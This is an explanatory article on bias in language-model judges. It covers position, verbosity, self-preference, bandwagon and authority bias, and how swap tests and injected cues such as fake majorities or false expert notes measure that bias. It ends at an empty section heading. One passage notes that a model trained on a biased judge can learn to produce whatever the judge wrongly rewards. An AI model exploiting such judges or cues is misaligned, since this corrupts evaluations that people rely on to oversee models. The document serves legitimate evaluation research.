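# Bias in language-model evaluators and whether better accuracy reduces it

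## What is a language-model judge, and what counts as bias in one?

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, most often text from another language model. Given a question, one or two answers and grading instructions, it returns a score or a preference. Researchers and companies use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, work badly on open-ended requests such as writing a travel blog post. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made this argument in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", a name still in use.

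### Pairwise and pointwise judging

In pairwise judging the prompt holds a question and two answers, and the model picks the better one. A short prompt of this kind might read:

> Compare the two answers and decide which is better. Give one sentence of explanation, then reply A, B or tie.
>
> Question: Which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11?
>
> Answer A: 3.8, because 0.8 is greater than 0.11.
>
> Answer B: 3.11, because 11 is greater than 8.

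A good judge returns something like "Answer A compares the decimals correctly. Verdict: A." In pointwise judging, the prompt contains only one answer and the verdict is a number, commonly from 1 to 10. Prompts used in practice need not be much longer. With the pointwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives its reasoning and then a score on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Some prompts also include a reference solution, which helps when the judge may not know the answer.

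Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise judging avoids this problem, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that its scores may shift more when the judge model changes. The two formats can also disagree. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each, and also score every answer on its own. On a ten-point scale, the scores within a pair differed on average by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, yet the same models kept picking winners in pairwise mode. A pairwise verdict alone doesn't show the size of the difference between two answers, which is sometimes close to zero.

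### Uses, and the labels behind "accuracy"

Some public leaderboards rely on judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the GDPval-AA v2.1 test, in which a panel of judges compares the work of two models at a time on 220 office-style tasks. The results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

Judges also supply the reward in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model writes several responses to each query, a judge scores them, and training pushes the model towards the responses that score higher than the others. A biased judge does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

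Companies use judges to test and monitor products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the output of MagicSchool, an AI product for schools. At first, only 0.6 percent of their alarms were correct. Repeated runs, better-matched judge models and softer grading instructions raised that to 49 percent.

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a reference label. The label can be a checked answer for a maths question, but for open-ended requests it is usually a human preference. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and about 30,000 from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists benchmarks labelled by experts, by ordinary users and, in one case, by another model,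 GPT-4-Turbo. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that human labels introduce human bias.

Human labels are also noisy. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 percent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on only 81 percent. Because the experts disagreed this often, matching their labels is a weaker achievement than it sounds.

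A raw match rate can also make a judge look better than it is when one label dominates. If 95 of 100 answers are acceptable, a judge that passes everything is 95 percent accurate but misses all five unacceptable answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges warns of this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, argue more generally that the usual agreement figures do not correct for chance and so overstate how well judges tell good answers from bad.

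### Cues, invariance and relevance

Spurious context is anything in the judge's input that has no bearing on the quality in question. A cue is one specific piece of it. Add the line "90 percent of people prefer Answer B" to the prompt above and the line is a cue, since 3.8 stays larger than 3.11 whatever people prefer. (Both the numbers and the imaginary majority come from the examples in Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a test of seven LLM judges and eight cheaper models that return probabilities in place of text.)

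An unbiased judge gives the same verdict with the cue as without it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, write this property, invariance, as an equation:

P(Y | X, B) = P(Y | X) for every B

Here Y is the verdict, X is the task input (the question, the answers and the grading instructions) and B is the cue. The left side is the probability of a verdict given the task and the cue, and the right side is its probability given the task alone. The equation compares probabilities because a language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. When the cue is the order of the answers, Y must identify the preferred answer by its text, not its position. A judge that prefers the same text before and after the answers are swapped is invariant, even though it prints "A" one time and "B" the other.

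Their example uses OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. When asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space, o1 correctly answered that it is not visible to the naked eye. When the prompt also included a made-up consensus that the wall is visible, o1 reversed its answer.

A judge can be invariant and still inaccurate. A judge that chooses by coin toss satisfies the equation, but on pairs with one correct answer it picks that answer only half the time.

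Invariance is also not always desirable, because whether a piece of context is spurious depends on the task. Length is irrelevant when the task is to say which of two answers is correct, so a judge that rewards it is biased. But a judge should consider length if the user asked for two sentences. Length can also be a sign of completeness. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some of the five judges favored padding and others penalized it. But when the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five chose the complete answer in 88 to 100 percent of cases, a preference that training should preserve.

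Lukassen and colleagues include a test in which the judge's verdict should change. They add a flaw to the better answer's reasoning but leave its final result intact. A judge that gives the same verdict as before has missed the flaw.

Other cases are open to dispute. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the better answer, many of their judges turned against that answer. This counts as bias if the citation is irrelevant, but some of the citations were implausible, and distrusting an answer with a fake source may be sound judgement. The researchers concede that only a test with real citations could settle this.

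An expert's opinion raises a similar difficulty because an honest opinion is evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case where the opinion could add no further evidence. A judge with software tools checked a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. It still failed the run, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99, because its prompt included a false note from a supposed expert.

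### Chance, bias and plain error

A bad verdict isn't necessarily a biased one, because some verdicts change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice to five LLM judges from 2026. On a set of mostly open-ended questions, the judges changed between 1.8 percent (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 9.3 percent (Claude Haiku 5.5) of their verdicts. When Yagubyan tested two older and smaller judges, an average of 13.6 percent of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair of answers. But Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so this figure probably includes some position bias as well as chance.

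Directional bias pushes verdicts one way, but it can be hard to tell which way. *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a forum post about the older model Llama 2, describes a test in which the model classified snippets of film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It got 100 percent of the positive snippets right but only 15 percent of the negative ones, which looked like a bias towards positive verdicts. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the letters, however, the model leaned towards "(B) Negative". It still leaned towards B when they printed option B above option A, so it was favouring the letter itself rather than positive verdicts or the last option. With the labels P and N, the model got 75 percent of the positive snippets and 96 percent of the negative ones right.

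Plain error is a wrong verdict that no cue explains. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it judged an incorrect answer to be correct. Telling the model to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and adding a solution it had produced separately to the prompt cut them to 3. Such errors can be hard to distinguish from bias. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when it worked alone, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Those answers are still task input, not a cue, because a judge cannot disregard the text it has to grade.

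Random error and bias need different remedies. Repeated runs average out random error. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority over 50 runs with 95 percent probability. Repetition does not remove bias, because a majority vote over biased verdicts is still biased. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which deals with product release decisions, points out that adding more tasks reduces sampling noise but does not change a judge's bias.

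In *Judging the Judges* (not the 2026 paper of the same name), Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judges to distinguish bias from chance. They repeated prompts to see whether verdicts were stable, then swapped the order of the answers to see whether the winner changed, and recorded which position gained. The capable judges gave stable verdicts when prompts were repeated, but their verdicts still changed with the order, so chance could not explain the effect. The position that gained varied from task to task, even for the same judge, so a statement such as "this model favours the first answer" needs to specify the task.

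### The 2023 reports and the list since

Two papers from spring 2023 drew attention to the problem, using judges that are now several generations old. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2023) compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 80 questions. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5 percent of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5 percent when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and Vicuna won 51.3 percent when first and 23.8 percent when second. Both judges had instructions in the prompt not to let the order affect them. When Vicuna faced Alpaca-13B, a weaker opponent, GPT-4 changed only 4 of its 80 verdicts with the order, which suggests that position mostly affects close calls.

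A month later Zheng and colleagues described three biases. They tested position bias by swapping the order of two very similar answers. GPT-4 gave a consistent result in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 percent and Claude-v1 in 23.8 percent. They tested verbosity bias by taking 23 answers that contained a list and padding each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer higher 91.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7 percent of the time. The third bias was "self-enhancement", a judge's preference for its own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 percent higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor its own. The data were limited, and Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether the models had this bias.

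Later work has added to the list. The entries below come mainly from the catalogue that Lukassen and colleagues tested and from *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026).

- Position bias: the judge favours an answer for its place in the prompt.
- Verbosity bias: the judge favours a longer answer even when the extra length adds nothing.
- Self-preference, the later name for self-enhancement: the judge favours its own output beyond what quality justifies.
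- Family bias: the judge favours output from related models, as when Claude Opus prefers an answer from Claude Sonnet.
- Author-label bias, or "compassion fade": the verdict shifts when a well-known model's name stands on an answer.
- Bandwagon bias: the judge sides with a claimed majority.
- Authority bias: a citation or an expert's name earns credit whatever the evidence.
- Sentiment bias: an emotional tone, cheerful or angry, changes the verdict.
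- Distraction: an irrelevant detail about an answer or its author changes the verdict.
- Identity bias, which the catalogue calls "diversity": the verdict shifts with a note that the author belongs to some social group.
- Formatting bias: good grammar or a neat layout lifts scores on criteria that have nothing to do with either.
- Fallacy oversight: a correct final result hides broken reasoning. This is a missed flaw more than a reaction to a cue.

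The 2023 figures no longer describe the judges in use. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for their five LLM judges from 2026. For their two judges of the 2024 generation, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it changed 37 and 21. The newer judges were also more accurate, scoring 72 to 80 percent on the mostly open-ended set, compared with 56 and 65 percent for the older two. But their reactions to emotional tone and citations had not weakened. Does making a judge more accurate also make it less swayed by things that should not affect its verdict?

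## How is sensitivity to irrelevant context measured?

Testing whether better accuracy reduces bias requires measuring both in the same judge. The usual way to measure bias is to change one cue, keep the rest of the prompt the same and see whether the verdict changes. When the cue is the order of two answers, researchers call this a swap test.

### The swap test

The judge compares the two answers in one order and then, in a separate request, in the opposite order. For each verdict, the experimenter matches the winning position to the answer shown there. The verdict is stable if the same answer wins both times, and the judge has flipped if the winner changes.

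Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs this way, and the reference labels mark one answer in each pair as better. The 200 verdicts might come out like this:

| Pairs | Better answer in first slot | Better answer in second slot | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | right | picked the better answer twice |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | picked the worse answer twice |
| 16 | right | wrong | picked the first slot twice |
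| 4 | wrong | right | picked the second slot twice |

These counts give four measures:

- Order-averaged accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The 70 pairs contribute 140 right verdicts and the 20 flipped pairs contribute one each, which makes 160 out of 200, or 80 percent.
- Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, here 70 percent.
- The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes, here 20 percent.
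- Directional position preference is how far the share of first-slot choices lies from 50 percent. The 80 stable pairs contribute one first-slot choice each, the 16 contribute two and the 4 contribute none. That makes 112 out of 200, or 56 percent.

Order-averaged accuracy equals consistent accuracy (the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders) plus half the flip rate, because a judge that flips on a pair is right in exactly one of the two orders. Two judges can therefore have the same accuracy but very different flip rates. On 100 pairs, a judge scores 80 percent if it is right in both orders on 80 and wrong in both on 20, or if it is right in both orders on 60 and flips on 40. The flip rate is zero in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

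Accuracy measured in a single order can be even more misleading. The judge in the table scores 86 percent if the better answer always comes first and 74 percent if it always comes second. This matters in practice because some benchmarks store the better answer first. The standard loading script for RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with one preferred answer each, puts every preferred answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore had to randomise the order.

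*Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines position bias as the gap between these two accuracies, which here is 86 minus 74, or 12 points. The judge favours the first slot if the gap is positive and the second if it is negative.

The flip rate needs no reference labels. If one answer is better, a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders, and we don't need to know which answer is better to count that error. But the flip rate misses errors that are the same in both orders, so the 10 pairs on which the judge is wrong twice count as consistent.

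A judge can also have a high flip rate but no overall directional preference. If the 20 flips had split evenly between the slots, the judge would have chosen the first slot half the time, although order would still have decided a fifth of its pairs. Something similar happened with the two small judges in Yagubyan's experiment. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first slot on 21 of the 29 questions, more than chance would explain. GPT-4.1-mini did so on only 17, which is compatible with no overall preference. Yet when each question was tested separately, both judges significantly favoured one slot on 24 of the 29.

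Other studies use different names for these measures. Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, report "position consistency", which is 100 percent minus the flip rate, and "preference fairness", which describes how strongly a judge leans towards one slot. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also lists the flip rate as "conflict rate". Zheng and colleagues had already split the inconsistent verdicts of 2023 judges into those biased towards the first answer and those biased towards the second.

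### Ties, prompt layout and close calls

Many prompts allow the judge to call two answers equal, so a verdict can change without reversing. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this affects the results. Four open models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, with each summary limited to about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24 percent (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1).

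The researchers then added an "equal" option. Without it, and with the article printed above the summaries, GPT-5-mini had reversed its winner on 27.1 percent of pairs when the summaries switched order. With the option, it did so on only 12.8 percent, but on another 26.4 percent it named a winner in one order and called the summaries equal in the other. The option therefore roughly halves the flip rate if only full reversals count, but raises it to 39.2 percent if every changed verdict counts.

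A judge can also avoid flips by declaring a tie. In one version of the experiment, the judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of comparisons and picked the same winner both times on only 9 to 29 percent. Zarei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a judge picks the same winner in both orders, along with the flip rate.

The favoured slot depends on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot both times on 52 percent of pairs and the second slot both times on 1 percent. When the article came after them, the figures were 7 and 26 percent. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured slot was the one next to the article. A claim such as "this model prefers the first answer" should therefore specify the prompt. Wei and colleagues define a judge as the combination of a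 model and a prompt template.

The flip rate also depends on which pairs are tested. Across more than 150,000 verdicts, Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt's parts. A test set full of near-equal answers will produce a high flip rate even with a judge that rarely flips on clear cases, so flip rates from different test sets are not directly comparable. Similar wording is a poor predictor of flips, since the pairs that flipped in the summary experiment were barely more alike in wording than the pairs that did not.

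### Altered prompts and the robustness rate

Cue injection tests sensitivity to cues other than order. The experimenter collects a verdict on a clean prompt, then adds the cue and asks again. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a framework that automates this procedure for 12 types of bias, and Lukassen and colleagues built their test of 2026 judges on it. Some cues are fixed sentences, such as the claim that 90 percent of people prefer one answer. Others have to fit the answer, so a language model writes them, for instance by rewriting the answer in an angry tone.

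The robustness rate is the share of altered prompts on which the verdict stays the same:

RR = altered prompts with an unchanged verdict / all altered prompts

If a made-up majority changes 12 verdicts out of 100, the robustness rate is 88 percent. When the alteration is a swap, the robustness rate is 100 percent minus the flip rate.

The result depends on where the experimenter puts the cue. An added citation will turn correct verdicts into wrong ones only if it is on the worse answer when the judge rewards citations, or on the better answer when the judge distrusts them. CALM put its invented citations on the worse answer, while Lukassen and colleagues tried both. Among the cheaper models they tested, putting the citation on the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66 to 81 percent, so an experimenter who had run only that version could have mistaken the bias for an improvement.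 With the citation on the better answer, the median model's accuracy fell to 41 percent.

A control cue helps show what a judge is reacting to. Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying that an answer's author belonged to a particular social group and, as a control, a note saying that the author was a software engineer. With the cheaper models, each kind of note changed only 3 or 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, so the small effect came from the presence of a note rather than the group it named.

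An altered prompt is a fair test only if the cue doesn't change the quality of the answer. An angry rewrite, for example, may also be less clear, which could justify a different verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tried to prevent this in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. After a model had rewritten the answers, a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) compared them again, and the researchers dropped every pair on which it disagreed with the original human preference. This filter removes obvious failures, but it uses one language-model judge to check a test meant for others. If the filtering model is itself swayed by a cue, the filter may remove the pairs on which that cue has the strongest effect.

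Self-preference needs other measures, since an experimenter cannot change who really wrote an answer and keep the text the same.

Counting changed verdicts also misses smaller effects. Because the cheaper models return probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues could see when a cue moved a model's preference without reversing it. In the tests of citations, order, majority opinion and emotional tone, the median model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on 19 to 24 percent of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. This happened about as often as the verdict changed. When the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged, the median model's probability moved by only 0.3 points on average. The shifts that left the verdict unchanged would affect training that used the probability as a reward, though not a simple count of wins.

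*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) offers a similar measure for judges that give graded preferences. It averages the difference between the judgements from the two orders, either squared or unsquared. Squaring gives extra weight to large shifts, and the choice can change the conclusion. When the judge gave its verdict without written reasoning, the squared difference always fell, even when the unsquared difference rose.

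### Separating bias from error

A judge's ordinary errors can distort a test of this kind. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that claims the square root of 36 is 7. If a judge prefers this answer both before and after the experimenter adds a citation, the second wrong verdict is not evidence that the citation swayed it.

Their measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, therefore starts from the pairs that the judge got right on the clean prompt:

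BSR = pairs right before the cue and wrong after it / pairs right before the cue

This prevents a weak judge from looking biased merely because it makes many mistakes. But it ignores every verdict that the cue changes from wrong to right, and with position bias this can hide most of the effect. The same verdicts from the judge in the table give two different rates, depending on which order is used as the clean prompt. If the clean prompt has the better answer first, the judge gets 86 pairs right and then gets 16 of those wrong after the swap, a rate of 18.6 percent. If the clean prompt has the better answer second, it gets 74 right and then gets 4 of those wrong, a rate of 5.4 percent.

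JudgeBiasBench puts the better answer first in its clean prompts for position bias, so its rate reflects a preference for the first slot but largely misses a preference for the second. Counting changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues also report these counts and apply McNemar's test, which checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. The difference can be small compared with the total. Across all the cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right.

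### Repeated runs

The experimenter sends the identical prompt again to count the verdicts that change by chance. Suppose the judge in the table changes 10 out of 100 verdicts on repetition. Its flip rate of 20 percent then overstates the effect of order, because repetition alone would produce about half of it.

Lukassen and colleagues make this correction for every cue. They call the share of verdicts that survive a repetition the consistency rate (CR), and subtract the robustness rate from it:

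Excess = CR − RR

For the judge in the table, the excess is 90 minus 80, or 10 points. This figure can slightly understate the bias, because random variation sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused. The researchers count a judge as biased only when the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 points.

The correction changed the comparison substantially. The median cheaper model looked more robust than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate alone, but was more robust in only three by the excess. The robustness rate had made most of the cheaper models look less biased than they were because they almost never change a verdict by chance.

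Wei and colleagues correct for noise in a different way. They assume that the judge has an underlying verdict and that with probability q it prints the opposite one. The underlying accuracy in each order is then:

underlying accuracy = (observed accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q)

A q of 5 percent produces about 10 changes in 100 repetitions, since noise can change the verdict in either of the two runs. Correcting for this noise raises the observed accuracies from 86 and 74 percent to 90 and 76.7 percent, and the gap between the orders from 12 points to 13.3. The uncorrected gap understates position bias because noise moves both accuracies towards 50 percent. The flip rate overstates it, since a judge with no position bias and the same noise would still flip on about 10 percent of pairs.

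Noise can produce only a limited rate of conflicting verdicts, however. A judge that chooses at random between A and B contradicts itself on half of all pairs when their order is swapped, and one that chooses at random between A, B and a tie does so on two-thirds. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a swap test of three small judges on 1,120 pairs, in which verdicts conflicted on 25 percent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44 percent for Qwen3-4B and 76 percent for Llama 3 8B. Llama's rate is too high for random choice, so a preference for one slot must be involved. For the other two, only repeated runs could show how much of the conflict comes from order.

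### Stable verdicts that depend on order

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same prompt again. Developers often take high reliability as a sign that a judge is trustworthy. *Reliability without Validity*, by Norman and colleagues, is the largest test of this assumption. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges made by nine providers. The judges evaluated 2,391 comparisons with human preferences from MT-Bench, 350 items with objectively correct answers from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench.

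The study had three parts. In the first, each judge gave one verdict per item, and the researchers compared it with the reference label. In the second, 17 of the judges saw every MT-Bench and JudgeBench item in both orders, three to five times each, which let the researchers calculate test-retest reliability and flip rates. In the third, all 21 judges saw the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and the researchers measured what they call "position bias", the distance between the share of first-slot wins and one half. For the judge in the worked example, it would be 0.06.

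The table below shows five of the judges. A test-retest reliability of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Test-retest (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.047 |
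| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |

On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges and also the highest flip rate. A judge can score high on both because a preference for a position can be as repeatable as a preference for an answer. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect test-retest reliability, since it gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, but it flips on every pair when the answers are swapped. Measuring the effect of order therefore requires swapping the answers, because repeating a prompt only measures noise.

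Minimax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but its verdicts were less consistent across repeated runs and it showed little overall preference for either slot. More of its flips were probably due to noise, or to preferences that cancelled out across items. Averaging repeated runs would reduce Minimax's flips much more than Qwen's.

The position-bias column needs some caution because Qwen's reported value, 0.192, seems too high for its flip rate. In a choice between two answers, the share of first-slot wins can differ from one half by at most half the flip rate, which for Qwen is about 0.095. Ties may account for the mismatch, since MT-Bench allows them, but Norman and colleagues do not explain it. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this column, because Qwen's flip rate is far higher than random variation would produce in a model with near-perfect repeatability.

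The settings also limit how far the results apply to judges in normal use. All the judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic and so raises test-retest reliability. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95 percent of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70 percent at temperature 1. They also used a single prompt template and suppressed the reasoning that many newer models do before they answer. The judges might behave differently with reasoning on.

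The study's accuracy figures also depend on the measure. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label on 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The correction, which Norman and colleagues present as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. With three equally likely labels, correcting for chance would turn a match rate of 85 percent into a kappa of about 0.78. The match rate excludes comparisons that humans called a tie. Kappa appears to include them, and if so, much of the remaining gap comes from ties.

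### Invariance and sensitivity to real changes

A judge can also pass a bias test because it barely responds to the answers at all. If it calls every pair a tie, it never flips. If it always prints "A", it fails a swap test completely, but no fake citation or invented majority will ever change its verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that every measure of invariance therefore needs a second measure beside it. They describe a judge by two coordinates:

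- Invariance (S) is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
- Sensitivity (R) is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

An ideal judge scores 1 on both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both of these judges are useless, but a simple average would give each of them 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither score limits the other, so even perfect results on bias tests don't show whether a judge notices real differences.

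The experiment used one kind of flaw, scientific claims that go further than the evidence. An edit could take a cautious sentence about a method that may work in one river basin and widen the claim to all basins, or replace "may improve" with a confident assertion. Control edits changed only the format, the register or the order of the clauses. Three people independently labelled all 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original. An edit counted only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not.

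Harmless edits were hard to write. The researchers planned to pad some sentences as a control, but the model that wrote the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add new claims. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, the annotators disagreed about whether extra detail changed the meaning, and the researchers dropped the length edits. Tests of verbosity bias that rely on automatic padding without a human check could have the same problem.

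Seven judges then graded the sentences on a numerical scale. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts by choosing a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or above. On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5 percent of the harmless edits (an invariance of 0.945) and only 31.9 percent of the edits that mattered (a sensitivity of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with a sensitivity of 0.561 at an invariance of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had a higher invariance, 0.979, but a sensitivity of only 0.093, so a bias test alone would have ranked it above Haiku.

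The high invariance is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose the thresholds to achieve it. A looser threshold would have caught more of the real changes but also reacted to more of the harmless ones. The flaw was also subtle, and most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models. Judges do much better on crude flaws, such as the truncated answers in the 2026 *Judging the Judges*. The figure of 0.319 therefore does not estimate how often judges miss flaws in general. But it does show why a lower flip rate is not always an improvement, since making a judge less responsive to everything also lowers its flip rate.

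## Why would better accuracy be expected to remove bias, and where does that argument stop?

When one answer in a pair is better, a judge that changes its preference after the answers are swapped must be wrong at least once. Position bias therefore lowers accuracy, and a sufficiently accurate judge cannot have much of it. This argument is correct, but it applies only to pairs in which one answer is better.

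### Every flip contains an error

Suppose that every pair has one right answer and the judge has to pick a winner. Let a be the order-averaged accuracy, w the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders, and f the flip rate. A pair that is wrong in both orders contributes two errors, and a flipped pair contributes exactly one. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore

1 − a = w + f/2

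and so

f = 2(1 − a − w)

For the judge in the swap-test example, this gives 2(1 − 0.8 − 0.1), or 20 percent. Since w can't be negative, the flip rate is at most 2(1 − a). At 90 percent accuracy, no more than 20 percent of verdicts can flip, and at 100 percent none can.

This identity is an original derivation, but similar results have been published. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, note the step behind it, that the accuracies in the two orders sum to one on a flipped pair. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a similar limit for two classifiers. If one has error rate R and the other's is at most ε higher, they disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. This applies to a judge because its verdicts in the two orders can be treated as two classifiers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives such a limit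 from the triangle inequality, since two predictions can differ only if at least one is wrong. Disagreement reaches the limit in an example by Marx and colleagues, where four classifiers are each wrong on a different quarter of 100 points and any two disagree on 50.

The cap on the flip rate is low only when accuracy is near perfect. The judge in the example could raise its accuracy from 80 to 90 percent by correcting the 10 percent of pairs it got wrong in both orders, which would leave its flip rate at 20 percent. It could reach the same accuracy by answering the flipped pairs correctly in both orders, which would reduce its flip rate to zero.

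Real judges can flip far less often than the cap allows. Shaik and colleagues tested four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, and the models flipped on 32 to 50 percent of them. In the original order, the models were right on 60 to 69 percent of the stable pairs and 47 to 51 percent of the flipped ones. For Qwen3-8B, which flipped on 37 percent, these figures imply an order-averaged accuracy between 56 and 62 percent. The cap at that accuracy is at least 76 percent, about twice the actual flip rate. More than half of the model's errors were on pairs it got wrong in both orders.

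More accurate judges tend to flip their verdicts less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges on one dataset. Some of that correlation is automatic, because flips count as errors and so lower accuracy.

### Pairs with no better answer

If two answers are equally good, picking either one is not a mistake, so a judge can change its choice when the order is swapped without losing accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs have a clear winner and 30 are equal. A judge could get all 70 right in both orders and pick whichever answer came first on the other 30. It would be 100 percent accurate on the pairs with a clear winner, but its choice would change with the order on 30 percent of all pairs. A system whose answers always came first would win all 30 equal pairs.

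Zarei and colleagues suggest that in their summary experiment, the judge relied on position when it had to name a winner but found little difference in quality. This is plausible but untested, because they measured how similar the summaries were, not how much they differed in quality. Whatever the cause, the effect on ranking was large. They grouped the summaries into 800 sets of three, and in the worst setting the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in only 117 sets.

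A benchmark can include equal pairs by making "tie" the correct verdict. The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* did this by putting an identical answer in both slots, so any preference had to come from position. When ties are allowed, the identity no longer holds exactly, because both verdicts on a pair can be wrong in different ways. But a changed verdict still means at least one error, so the cap of 2(1 − a) on the share of changed verdicts still holds.

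Identical answers are easy to recognise, but near-equal ones are harder to test. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much verdicts vary between repeated runs, found the most variation on near-ties. It checked for position bias only on a pair of models that clearly differed in quality, and it acknowledges that some position effect may remain on the near-ties. The missing check on near-ties matters for leaderboards because the top systems are often close in quality.

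### Inputs that the test leaves out

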